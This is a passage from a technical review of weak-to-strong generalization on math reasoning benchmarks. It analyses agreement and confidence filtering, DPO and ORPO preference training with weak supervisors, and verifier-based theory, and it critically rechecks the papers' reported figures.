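Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models trained in the weak-to-strong set-up, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor. They also found that more capable models made more similar errors. Both findings are correlations, and neither concerns long mathematical solutions. If they also hold for such solutions, a better supervisor would give the student fewer wrong labels but would also teach it less that it doesn't already know. The remaining wrong labels would be harder to catch by comparing models' answers.

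### The student trains on the reasoning

Experimenters group solutions by final answer when scoring them, but supervised fine-tuning fits the model to every word of the supervisor's solution. In the roommates problem, the final answer is one number at the end of a few dozen words, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the reasoning.

This makes misfit ambiguous. If a student rewrites every sentence but keeps all of the supervisor's answers, its misfit is large for the text and zero for the answers. Misfit would be small for the text and large for the answers if the student instead copied the sentences and changed a digit in each result. The misfit theorem could apply word by word, with the vocabulary as the list of labels, but it would then guarantee only better prediction of the next word. Small errors accumulate over a solution, so a student that gets each of 20 steps right 99%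 of the time, independently, still makes a mistake in about 18% of its solutions.

The text of a solution matters even when the final answer is the same. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-70b on the GSM8K problems where its final answer agreed with Gemma-2b's, once with Gemma-2b's solutions and once with its own. Test accuracy was 42.9% with Gemma-2b's solutions and 59.2% with its own, although the problems and final answers were identical. Faulty reasoning probably does not explain the gap, since GPT-4o judged about 73% of the sampled solutions in each set error-free. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn better from solutions close to its own way of writing. The difference disappeared when Mistral-7b was the supervisor, so the effect depends on which model wrote the solutions.

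The student can pick up something harmful from a weak supervisor's text even when every answer in it is right. A theory that models only the answers has no term for this harm.

Yang and colleagues point out that the confidence term Burns and colleagues used in training was designed for a fixed list of labels and does not extend naturally to open-ended solutions.

### Neighbouring problems can have different answers

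The expansion theory requires every problem to have neighbours, but there is no agreed definition of neighbouring mathematics problems. Three possible definitions each have difficulties.

Paraphrases are the closest match to the film reviews. Rewording a problem doesn't change its answer, so it still makes sense to require the student to answer both versions alike. But expansion also requires that many of the problems the supervisor got wrong have reworded versions it got right. Benchmarks rarely include the same problem in two wordings, and a supervisor that misunderstands "twice as many" may also misunderstand other ways of saying it.

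Problems with the same structure and different numbers are more common. If Bob has 12 roommates instead of 10, John has 29. The same method now gives a different answer, so a student that gave both problems the same answer would be wrong on at least one. Robustness would have to mean using the same method on both, which comparing final answers can't establish.

Closeness in wording is even worse. If we delete "twice as many as" from the original problem, John has five more roommates than Bob, which makes 15, the weak supervisor's wrong answer to the original. This neighbour's correct label would therefore pull the student towards the mistake, whereas correctly labelled neighbours among film reviews pull it towards the right label.

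The neighbours might also be pairs of a problem and a proposed answer, labelled "right" or "wrong". The pairs (Bob has 10, John has 25) and (Bob has 12, John has 29) would then have the same label. But generating such neighbours requires knowing how the answer changes with the numbers, which amounts to having solved the problem.

Even with a suitable definition, the student has to be robust. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested models' robustness by turning GSM8K problems into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. The models of that time generally did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. Newer models may well be more robust, but they are already too good at GSM8K to serve as students.

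A more recent result shows fragility under an even smaller change, shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions without changing their content. In this 2026 study by Ding, which Althoubi cites, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, so part of the agreement between samples had come from the position of the options. The evidence is limited because students on a graduate course submitted the runs and did not log the model versions. Open-ended mathematics has no options to shuffle, but agreement there could also come from something other than the content of the problem.

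### A theory for solutions checked step by step

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) starts from sequences instead of adapting a theory of single labels. A generator writes a solution one step at a time, and a learned verifier accepts or rejects each step given the problem and the steps before it. During training, an oracle such as a human expert corrects the verifier. The verifier can make a soundness mistake, accepting a wrong step, or a completeness mistake, rejecting a correct one.

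Forbidding soundness mistakes, in which the learner accepts a wrong step, can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate verifiers and one of them is perfect. A learner can follow the majority of the candidates that the oracle has not yet contradicted. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects, and in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, the bound falls to 44 mistakes in total.

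A good verifier can greatly improve a poor generator. If a generator has a 50% chance of producing a correct next step when the previous steps are correct, it completes a ten-step solution without error about once in a thousand attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, it succeeds about 99% of the time. The main theorem covers learned verifiers, which are imperfect. The combined system either returns a solution or answers "I don't know", and the verifier's soundness error rate bounds how often the system returns a wrong solution. The system can also use several generators, provided that at least one of them has a reasonable chance of producing a correct step at each point.

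Most of the five classification assumptions disappear in this theory:

- **Error rate.** A correct next step can be rare, so nothing has to be right more than half the time.
- **Neighbours and robustness.** The theory uses neither.
- **Not reproducing the supervisor's errors.** The oracle makes no errors to reproduce.
- **Single labels.** A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

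The theory also drops the assumption, made in a 2025 paper by Balcan and others, that solutions come from a fixed distribution. The problems still come from a fixed distribution, but the generator may change its solutions in response to the verifier.

In exchange, the theory requires an oracle that is always right about individual steps and a set of candidate verifiers that includes a perfect one. It therefore describes a weak generator under perfect supervision rather than a strong student under weak supervision. An answer key can't serve as the oracle because it doesn't locate the first wrong step. Balcan and colleagues show that stored solutions can replace the oracle if they include every correct solution to each training problem, which is feasible when each problem has only a few. Even the roommates problem has at least two correct solutions, and more if reworded versions count separately.

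They also prove that it matters which attempts the verifier trains on. In a case they construct, a verifier trained only on m recorded sessions between the generator and a perfect verifier must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or accept wrong ones at a rate of at least about d/m, where d measures the complexity of the set of candidate verifiers. Training on sessions shaped by the verifier's own decisions reduces the rate of wrong acceptances to about 1/m. This is because a learned verifier sometimes rejects a correct step, and the generator may then do things it never did in the recorded sessions. A student fine-tuned on a fixed set of its supervisor's solutions has a similar gap in its training, because at test time it has to continue from its own steps, which may contain mistakes its supervisor never made.

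## Training without an answer key: filtering by agreement and by confidence

Two experiments on GSM8K and MATH train a student without giving it the true answer to any training problem. Both first discard doubtful weak labels by checking whether generated answers agree. Yang and colleagues keep a problem if the weak model and the student reach the same final answer. Shi and colleagues keep a problem if the weak model reaches the same answer in enough of its attempts.

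### Agreement between supervisor and student

With Llama2-70b as the student and each of their three supervisors in turn, Yang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Split the data. They divided the GSM8K training problems in half, then added similar problems from another project until each half had 7,000. For MATH they kept MATH-500 for testing and split the other 12,000 problems evenly.
2. Train the weak supervisor on the first half, with true solutions.
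3. Have the supervisor solve the second half. The student sees the problems in this half but never their true solutions or answers.
4. Put four of the supervisor's solutions, picked at random, into Llama2-70b's prompt as worked examples, and have it solve the same problems. Nobody checks whether the four are right.
5. Keep the problems on which the two final answers match.
6. Fine-tune Llama2-70b on those problems, using the supervisor's solutions, its own, or both.
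7. Repeat. The student trained on weak solutions and the student trained on Llama2-70b's own solutions each solve all the problems again. The problems on which they agree become the training set for a fresh copy of Llama2-70b. Yang and colleagues did this once on GSM8K and not at all on MATH.

Agreement is probably weaker evidence that an answer is correct in step 7 than in step 5. The two models in step 7 are copies of Llama2-70b trained on the same problems and the same final answers, so they are more likely to share mistakes. The paper's label accuracies, 88% to 92% on GSM8K, cover only the initial round.

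The GSM8K results, in per cent of test problems solved, were:

| | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 25.17 | 33.81 | 59.51 |
| Student trained on all weak solutions | 29.04 | 42.38 | 61.33 |
| Student with four weak examples, no training | 56.48 | 59.06 | 61.56 |
| Best student after filtering | 60.12 | 63.76 | 68.39 |

The strong ceiling was 71.95%. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the student trained on all of Gemma-2b's solutions recovered 8% of the performance gap, while the best student trained on filtered solutions recovered about 75%.

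Most of that improvement came before any training. With four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt, Llama2-70b scored 56.48%, which accounts for 31 of the 35 points by which the best student beat its supervisor. When Llama2-7b was the supervisor, in-context learning supplied 25 of 30 points. Filtering and fine-tuning contributed most of the improvement only when Mistral-7b was the supervisor, adding about 7 of 9 points.

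This is not apparent from the paper's headline comparison, in which the method beats training on all of Gemma-2b's solutions by 26.99 points. The method's student in that comparison trained on both kinds of solution and scored 56.03%, slightly less than the same model with four examples and no training. Yang and colleagues used this student in a later stage of preference training because it did best when allowed several attempts. Its pass@10 was 85.14%, compared with 80.14% for the student trained only on its own solutions.

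They traced the difference to variety. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, they drew ten solutions per problem from each student and grouped the ones with similar wording. The student trained only on its own solutions produced a single group on 37% of problems, compared with 8% for the student trained on both its own and the weak model's solutions. The weak solutions therefore added variety, though this didn't improve single-answer accuracy with Gemma-2b or Llama2-7b as supervisor.

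It is also odd that examples from Gemma-2b work so well, because at its accuracy about three of four randomly chosen solutions would end in a wrong answer. Llama2-70b scored 18.35% when it was told to think step by step and given no examples. The examples can't have taught it much correct mathematics. The choice of examples mattered more than the filter. When Yang and colleagues picked the four examples carefully, in-context accuracy rose from 56.48% to 64.06%, and filtering and fine-tuning then added only 0.69 points. They leave open how a supervisor without an answer key would find such examples.

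### What the filter itself contributes

When Gemma-2b or Llama2-7b was the supervisor, the best student was the one trained on its own solutions. The weak model supplied the worked examples, and its answers were used to filter the problems, but it wrote none of the text in the training set. We can measure the effect of this filtering by comparing three first-round training sets: all the solutions, those on which the models agreed, and those that matched the answer key. Yang and colleagues used the last set only for analysis.

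| Training set | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solutions, all | 29.04 | 42.38 | 61.33 |
| Weak solutions, models agree | 42.91 | 53.68 | 65.96 |
| Weak solutions, key confirms | 46.40 | 54.21 | 67.55 |
| Student's own solutions, all | 58.61 | 59.14 | 62.32 |
| Student's own solutions, models agree | 59.21 | 61.71 | 65.43 |
| Student's own solutions, key confirms | 63.86 | 64.29 | 66.64 |

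(The paper's main chart gives slightly different first-round values for Mistral-7b.)

For weak solutions, the agreement filter is a good substitute for an answer key. It achieved 80%, 96% and 74% of the improvement that filtering with the key produced. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence that being able to compare answers can replace knowing the correct ones.

The same filter captured 11%, 50% and 72% for the student's own solutions. The improvement with Gemma-2b was 0.6 points, which may be noise, because a score near 60% on 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Llama2-70b did nearly as well when trained on all the solutions it had written, right or wrong.

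A likely reason is that filtering by agreement with Gemma-2b discarded too many correct solutions. If the test accuracies also hold for the training problems, Gemma-2b's mistakes removed between 55% and 75% of the problems that Llama2-70b had solved correctly, depending on how much the two models' successes overlapped. Those problems were presumably harder than the ones that remained. Filtering with the answer key kept them, and the student trained on that selection scored 4.65 points higher. A better supervisor causes fewer correct solutions to be discarded, which fits the rise from 11% to 72%.

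### On MATH, small sets and mostly wrong labels

MATH was too hard for the procedure to run as designed. Gemma-2b and Llama2-70b agreed on only 448 of the 6,000 problems, and Mistral-7b and Llama2-70b on 584. Yang and colleagues found these sets too small to learn from, so they added randomly chosen problems that the models had disagreed on, bringing the totals to 1,000 and 2,000.

| | Llama2-7b | Gemma-2b | Mistral-7b |
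|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 4.4 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Student trained on all weak solutions | 5.8 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Student with four weak examples, no training | 11.4 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Best student after filtering | 14.0 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| Weak labels in the final training set that were right | 46.1 | 30.4 | 24.8 |

The strong ceiling was 17.8%. (One appendix table lists the students of Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b the other way round, so it's best not to rely on the difference between them.)

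The student trained on all of Gemma-2b's solutions scored 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning on weak labels, which worked for classification, is inadequate for difficult reasoning. That is plausible, but on 500 test problems the difference is 50 correct answers instead of 58, which chance could produce. The results from all three supervisors support the conclusion better, since no student trained on all of its supervisor's solutions scored more than 1.4 points above that supervisor.

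The label accuracies for Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b need care because they include the added problems. They make agreement look much less reliable than it was. We can estimate the accuracy of the agreed answers alone from other numbers in the paper. Gemma-2b answered 644 of the 6,000 problems correctly. Its training set of 1,000 had 304 correct labels, spread over 448 agreed problems and 552 random disagreements. If x of the agreed answers were right, the remaining 644 − x correct answers lay among 5,552 disagreements, and a random 552 of those would contain about a tenth of them. So

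x + (552/5,552) × (644 − x) ≈ 304

which gives x ≈ 266, or 59% of the agreed answers. The same calculation for Mistral-7b gives about 63%. Agreement had therefore raised label accuracy from roughly 11% and 14% to around 60%, and the added problems then brought it down to 30% and 25%.

It isn't clear that the additions helped. Without them, the best students scored 13.2% with Gemma-2b and 15.6% with Mistral-7b. With them, one score was 2.4 points higher (twelve test problems) and the other was 0.8 points lower (four problems).

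The GSM8K sets easily meet the expansion theory's condition on the weak error rate, and all three MATH sets fail it. Yet the best students outperformed their supervisors on MATH too, by 9.6 points in Llama2-7b's case. This doesn't refute the theory, which concerns the worst case, but the condition doesn't predict where the gains occur. In-context accuracy is a better predictor in Llama2-7b's case, where it accounts for 7.0 of the 9.6 points before the student has trained on any label.

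Yang and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with a newer student, Llama3-70b. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, in-context learning brought out most of its ability, and fine-tuning helped little or hurt. They then moved to OlympicArena, a harder set of olympiad-style problems, with Llama3-8b-instruct as supervisor. Of 313 test problems, the supervisor solved 37. The student solved 27 when given four examples in its prompt and 39 when trained on all the weak solutions, and the best student trained on filtered solutions solved 41. Training clearly helped more than the examples did, but filtering added only two problems.

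### Confidence within the weak model

Shi and colleagues removed the student from the first filter. Their supervisors, Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, were already tuned to follow instructions, so this experiment had no initial training on true solutions. The students were untuned versions of the much larger Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. The problems were the same ones Yang and colleagues had given their student.

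The supervisor attempts each problem ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. The most common answer becomes the label, and its share of the ten attempts is the confidence, so an answer that appears in seven attempts has a confidence of 70%. The student trains only on problems whose confidence meets a chosen threshold.

In a second stage, the trained student attempts the discarded problems. Those on which it is itself consistent enough rejoin the training set with the student's answers, and a fresh copy of the large model trains on the combined set. The best results were:

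| | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.80 | 23.8 | 48.36 | 11.4 |
| Student trained on all weak answers | 75.20 | 27.2 | 62.39 | 16.8 |
| After filtering | 80.28 | 34.4 | 71.11 | 21.2 |
| After relabelling | 81.50 | 35.2 | 72.94 | 21.8 |
| Strong ceiling | 80.36 | 33.2 | 75.66 | 19.6 |

(In three of the four columns the final student beats the strong ceiling, so PGR exceeds 100%.)

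The paper's tables give 27.2% for the Llama 3 student trained on all weak answers to MATH, which matches its reported PGR of 36.17%. The text of both the preprint and the published version gives 18.2% instead, which would put the student below its supervisor, with a PGR of about −60%. The two stages therefore added 8 points on MATH, not the 17 implied by the text.

In one respect this is a cleaner test than Yang and colleagues' experiment. The labels and solutions in the first stage come entirely from the weak model, so any gain the student makes there comes from text the weak model wrote. But Shi and colleagues report no in-context baseline. Given Yang and colleagues' results with Llama3-70b on the same two benchmarks, a few worked examples might have brought the Llama 3 student much of the way to 80% on GSM8K. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much the student learned from the training.

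To test whether final answers alone are enough, Shi and colleagues removed the reasoning and had the models answer GSM8K questions directly. The supervisor scored 14.6%, the ceiling model 30.93%, and the student 13.64%, slightly below its supervisor. (The matching figures for MATH repeat two of the GSM8K numbers and don't fit the PGR printed with them, so they are probably a copying error.) Shi and colleagues suggest that written steps let a student learn how to break a problem down even when the label is wrong.

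Shi and colleagues also tried the method on three classification datasets, using the model's raw output scores as the measure of confidence. It improved on plain training by about one point at most. All wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so consistency should reveal less there than on an open question. Shi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to their use of raw scores, but the task and the confidence measure changed together, so either explanation could be right.

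### Accurate labels or hard problems

Labels became steadily more accurate as the threshold rose. The students did not. After the first stage they scored:

| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79.37 | 27.2 | 68.68 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.51 | 29.8 | 70.96 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 30.0 | 69.74 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 31.4 | 70.35 | 15.8 |
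| 70% | 80.28 | 34.4 | 71.11 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.06 | 33.2 | 69.14 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.13 | 32.6 | 68.38 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.16 | 22.6 | 67.55 | – |

With Llama 3 on MATH, the student's accuracy peaked at a threshold of 70%. Requiring the supervisor to give the same answer all ten times produced the most accurate labels in the series but the worst student, whose 22.6% accuracy was below the supervisor's.

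Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the problems the filter removes. A weak model is consistent mainly on problems that are easy for it, so the mean difficulty of the training problems, on MATH's scale from 1 to 5, dropped from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 at the strictest threshold. The mix of topics also shifted, with counting and probability falling from 10.79% of the set to 4.31%. The student was therefore trained on easier problems but tested on the full range.

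The same trade-off probably applied to the agreement filter with Gemma-2b. No threshold can remove a mistake that the supervisor repeats in all ten attempts.

The difficulty explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Raising the threshold also shrinks the training set, and a small set alone can produce a poor student, as Yang and colleagues found with their 448 problems. Shi and colleagues could have separated the effects of difficulty and set size by training on random subsets of the same size, or on equally accurate labels with the original spread of difficulty, but they ran neither comparison.

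It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from filtering. Most of it came at the lowest threshold, where an answer needs only three votes out of ten. On GSM8K, the 30% threshold gave the Llama 3 student 4.2 of its 5.1 points and the DeepSeek student 6.3 of its 8.7. If the baseline student trained on single attempts, as its description suggests, then part of this gain comes from majority voting, which improves the labels without discarding any problems. The exception is Llama 3 on MATH, where the 30% threshold gained nothing over the baseline and the improvement as the threshold rises towards 70% does seem to come from filtering.

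A supervisor without a key would still have to choose a threshold. The best one was 70% in three of the four settings and 30% for DeepSeek on MATH, where 70% gave 16.4% accuracy, slightly worse than no filter. The top scores in the paper come from the best of seven or eight thresholds, judged by test accuracy, which requires the answer key. Burns and colleagues called a similar use of true accuracy cheating. On GSM8K every threshold beat the baseline, so any choice would have worked, but on MATH choosing without the key could have lowered the DeepSeek student's accuracy by nearly 5 points. Shi and colleagues list automatic threshold selection as a problem for future work.

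### Relabelling what the filter discarded

The second stage is meant to bring the hard problems back with better labels. On GSM8K, it improved on the first-stage student in all 16 Llama 3 runs, by 0.75 points on average, and in 12 of the 16 DeepSeek runs.

The relabelled problems needed a filter of their own. When Shi and colleagues returned all of them to the Llama 3 training set on GSM8K, whatever the student's confidence, accuracy stayed the same or fell:

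| First-stage threshold | First stage only | Relabelled, with second filter | Relabelled, no second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.99 | 80.89 | 78.31 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 81.50 | 78.84 |
| 70% | 80.28 | 81.19 | 80.28 |
| 80% | 80.06 | 80.74 | 79.59 |

The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because each filtered result in the third column is the best of four runs, while each unfiltered result in the fourth column comes from a single run. The conclusion still holds, because even the worst of the four filtered runs beat the unfiltered run in every row.

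On MATH, by contrast, the second stage improved only 4 of the 15 Llama 3 runs, and accuracy fell by a point on average. The reported gain from 34.4% to 35.2% is the best of the 15 and amounts to four test problems. For DeepSeek, 8 of 13 runs improved. These results don't support Shi and colleagues' claim that the second stage "consistently improves performance across all filtering thresholds".

The DeepSeek result looks better on a larger test. Shi and colleagues re-scored ten of those runs on about 5,000 MATH problems instead of 500, and nine of the ten beat their first stage. They say the models were not trained on these problems, which matters because the data split they inherited takes some of its training problems from MATH's original test set. They did not repeat the larger test for Llama 3.

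The Llama 3 runs on MATH do not fit the difficulty explanation well. Relabelling restored harder problems, raising the mean difficulty to as much as about 3.2, and partly restored the rarer topics, yet the student's accuracy fell in most runs. It should have risen if the loss of hard problems had been holding the student back. The restored problems probably included some with wrong labels, since the first-stage student solved only about a third of the test problems. If so, there was again a trade-off between difficulty and label accuracy, and relabelling shifted the balance without removing it.

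A third round on the DeepSeek models gave small further gains at best. The top score rose from 72.94% to 73.77% on GSM8K and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH, but on each benchmark only one of the three thresholds tried improved on the second round.

### Are these correction and expansion?

Shi and colleagues use the expansion theory to explain their two stages. They argue that filtering improves pseudolabel correction but reduces coverage expansion, which relabelling then restores, though their experiment measures neither effect.

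One would measure correction by counting how many of the wrongly labelled problems in the filtered set the trained student gets right. Filtering reduces the number of such problems, so a student could do better after filtering without having corrected any labels.

Coverage expansion would be measured by the first-stage student's accuracy on the discarded problems. The second stage comes close to measuring this, because the student answers those problems and the experimenters have the true answers. But the paper reports accuracy on the test set, which mixes problems like those the filter kept with problems like those it discarded. Relabelling assumes that expansion has already happened, and then turns uncovered problems into covered ones.

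The theory's other conditions are also untested. Shi and colleagues restate the bounds but don't define neighbouring problems, measure an expansion constant or check whether the student treats similar problems alike. They say the kept and discarded problems need similar distributions, but the theorem requires discarded problems to have enough neighbours among the kept ones. A hard problem might have such neighbours even if hard problems are rare in the training set. Yang and colleagues cite the theory only as a reason to expect students to copy weak errors.

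Still, the scores give a lower bound on how often a student succeeds where its supervisor fails. Gemma-2b solved 25.17% of the GSM8K test problems and its best student solved 60.12%, so the student must have solved at least 47% of the problems that Gemma-2b got wrong. Much of this apparent correction may not come from training on labels, since by the same arithmetic Llama2-70b solved at least 42% of those problems before it had trained on any label, with only four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt.

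## Weak solutions as contrasts, weak models as critics

The weak solutions that a filter discards can still be useful, because a student can learn to avoid wrong solutions. Yang and colleagues built the second stage of their method on this idea. After fine-tuning Llama2-70b on the solutions that passed the agreement filter, they went back to the full set of weak solutions and trained the student by preference optimization, using pairs of a better and a worse solution to the same problem.

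### Two ways to learn from a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It also keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference. Each response gets a reward:

reward = β × log(probability under the model / probability under the reference)

The constant β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a given change in probability. The loss for the pair is

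−log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, and the loss falls to 0.47.

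The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It would also be 0.47 if the chosen response had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6. DPO can therefore make a correct solution less probable, as long as the wrong one becomes less probable faster.

ORPO, a 2024 variant by Hong, Lee and Thorne, drops the reference and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response:

loss = −log P(chosen) + λ × (−log σ(log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)]))

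Here P is the model's typical probability per word of the response (a geometric mean), the odds are P/(1 − P), and λ weights the comparison. If P is 0.75 for the chosen response and 0.6 for the rejected one, the odds are 3 and 1.5, their ratio is 2, and the comparison term is −log(2/3), or 0.41. The first term grows whenever the chosen response becomes less probable, which discourages the drift that DPO allows. It also trains the student to write out the chosen solution even if that solution is wrong.

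### The student's majority answer decides

Yang and colleagues had no answer key to tell them which solution in a pair was better, so they used the student's own judgement:

1. Start from the student that trained on both the supervisor's solutions and its own.
2. Sample ten solutions from it for each training problem.
3. Find the most common final answer. If fewer than six of the ten samples end in it, discard the problem.
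4. Otherwise, treat that answer as correct and compare the weak supervisor's answer with it.
5. If the two match, the weak solution is the chosen one. Pick the rejected one at random from the student's samples with other answers.
6. If they differ, the weak solution is the rejected one. Pick the chosen one at random from the student's samples with the majority answer.
7. Train the student on the pairs for one pass, with DPO or ORPO.

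Every pair contains one weak solution and one student solution. When the supervisor and all ten samples give the same answer, there is nothing to reject, so the problem presumably yields no pair.

In the roommates problem, the weak supervisor leaves out the doubling and answers 15. Suppose eight of the student's ten samples answer 25. The confidence is then 0.8, so the problem is kept and 25 is treated as correct. The weak solution becomes the rejected solution, and one of the eight samples, perhaps the one that substitutes 10 into 2x + 5, becomes the chosen one. Mathematically, the two solutions differ mainly in whether they account for the word "twice", and training pushes the student towards the one that does.

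If the supervisor had answered 25, its solution would have been the chosen one, and the rejected one would have been one of the student's two samples that disagreed with its majority answer. If the student's samples had split five to five, the procedure would have dropped the problem. The procedure goes wrong if the student's majority answer is 15 and the supervisor answers 25, because it then rejects the correct solution.

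### Gains on GSM8K, and where they may come from

| Supervisor | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 14.2 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 14.8 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K by between 2.57 and 8.49 points, and ORPO raised it by between 3.79 and 7.88. With Mistral-7b as supervisor, the ORPO student exceeded the strong ceiling of 71.95% by three test problems.

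The largest gain was measured from a low baseline, because the Gemma-2b student trained on both kinds of solution had done worse than the one trained only on its own solutions. Measured from the best first-stage student, the better of the two losses added 4.4 points with Gemma-2b, 4.4 with Llama2-7b and 3.8 with Mistral-7b. These gains are still solid, and they vary less across models than the headline figures.

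Yang and colleagues tested whether the weak solutions contributed anything, or whether the student would have improved just by learning to prefer its own majority answers. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, they built both halves of each pair from the student's samples. DPO on these pairs took accuracy from 62.62% to 62.40% (−0.22 points), compared with a gain of 3.57 points when each pair included a weak solution. They argue that pairs made only from the student's samples rank frequent answers above infrequent ones, which the student already does.

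This is good evidence that the weak solutions mattered, though it comes from one run with one supervisor and one loss. The reason they mattered is less clear. Training against the student's own wrong samples did nothing, even though one would expect them to contain the mistakes it most needs to unlearn. The two sets of pairs also covered different problems, because when all ten of the student's samples agree, there is no minority answer to reject, but a weak solution with a different answer still makes a pair.

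A less flattering explanation is that the second stage partly repairs damage done by the first. Fine-tuning on Gemma-2b's text had hurt the student even when the answers were right, and Gemma-2b is wrong so often that most of its solutions probably ended up as rejected ones. Preference training would then push the student away from Gemma-2b's way of writing as well as from its mistakes. The results across supervisors fit this explanation. Adding weak solutions to the first-stage training set had lowered the student's score by 4.1 points with Gemma-2b and 1.1 with Llama2-7b, and raised it by 1.8 with Mistral-7b. Both preference losses then helped most with Gemma-2b and least with Mistral-7b. Three supervisors are too few to confirm the explanation, however. A control that rejected weak solutions whether or not their answers were right would show how much of the gain comes from style, but Yang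 and colleagues didn't run one.

### Why DPO and ORPO diverge on MATH

On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points and ORPO raised it by 1.0 to 2.2. On 500 test problems, those are losses of 7 to 13 problems and gains of 5 to 11. (Exchanging the starting scores of Gemma-2b's and Mistral-7b's students, which the paper's tables list inconsistently, changes the size of these differences but not their signs.)

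Yang and colleagues say that the difficulty of MATH compromises the student's judgement and introduces errors into the pairs. They don't report how many problems passed the threshold or how often the majority answer was right. A pair is always ranked correctly when the majority answer is right, because the other solution has a different answer and must be wrong. The ranking is reversed only if the majority answer is wrong and the other solution is right. Suppose the majority is right on 60% of the kept problems, and on the rest the other solution is right one time in ten. Then 60% of the pairs are ranked correctly, 4% are reversed, and 36% compare two wrong solutions.

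Supervisor errors therefore affect pairs less than labels. With these numbers, 40% of the labels would be wrong, but only 4% of the comparisons are reversed. The supervisor's weakness even helps, because the supervisor is unlikely to be right where the student is confidently wrong.

Pairs with two wrong solutions do harm, because both losses favour the wrong majority answer over the alternative, and ORPO also trains the student to write it out. Wrong majority answers should therefore hurt ORPO at least as much as DPO, but the opposite happened. Yang and colleagues take a better explanation from three other 2024 studies, in which DPO lowered performance on MATH because its loss lacks regularization. That fits the drift described above, in which chosen and rejected solutions both become less probable. ORPO also had more chances to do well, since Yang and colleagues tried three values for the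 weight on its comparison term.

They also claim that the ORPO students surpass the strong ceiling on problems of levels 4 and 5, which make up 262 of the 500 test problems. Across all levels, every ORPO student scored below the ceiling of 17.8%, so any student that led on the hard problems must have trailed by more on the easier ones. Any such lead is also based on few correct answers, because the ceiling model solved only 89 problems in total. The ceiling model was fine-tuned on true solutions, with no preference stage. A fairer comparison would also train the ceiling model on pairs ranked by the answer key.

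### The OlympicArena test

In the paper's most realistic experiment, Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a set of olympiad-style problems. Yang and colleagues gave the student models 6,020 questions without answers and tested them on 313 others.

Before preference training, the student solved 37 of the 313 problems, as many as its supervisor. Afterwards it solved 49 (15.65%). The paper's baseline, a student fine-tuned on all the weak solutions, solved 39 (12.46%). This was a single run on a small test, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but the preference stage helped much more here than the filtering stage, whose best student solved 41.

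The supervisor in this experiment was at least as accurate as the student it was improving. The result therefore shows that combining two equally accurate models can produce a better one, which is useful but isn't quite weak-to-strong supervision.

### The difference between two weak models

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) takes its contrast from within the weak side. It needs two versions of the weak model, one from before a round of preference training and one from after. When the trained version writes a response, each candidate for the next word gets the score

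(1 − α) × log(probability after / probability before) + α × log(probability after)

and words far less probable than the trained version's top choice are excluded. Suppose the trained version gives word A a probability of 0.5 and word B 0.3, while the earlier version gave them 0.5 and 0.1. Ordinary greedy decoding picks A. With α at 0.5, A scores −0.35 and B scores −0.05, so the decoder picks B, the word that training made more likely. A mistake that both versions are equally prone to gets no boost from the first term, because the two probabilities cancel.

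The first term is DPO's reward, word by word and without β, so this procedure favours responses that the weak model's own training would reward. (The paper's proof that it raises the average reward under random sampling contains an algebraic slip, and the result fails in simple cases. It does hold at each step if the decoder always takes the top-scoring word, as it did in the experiments.)

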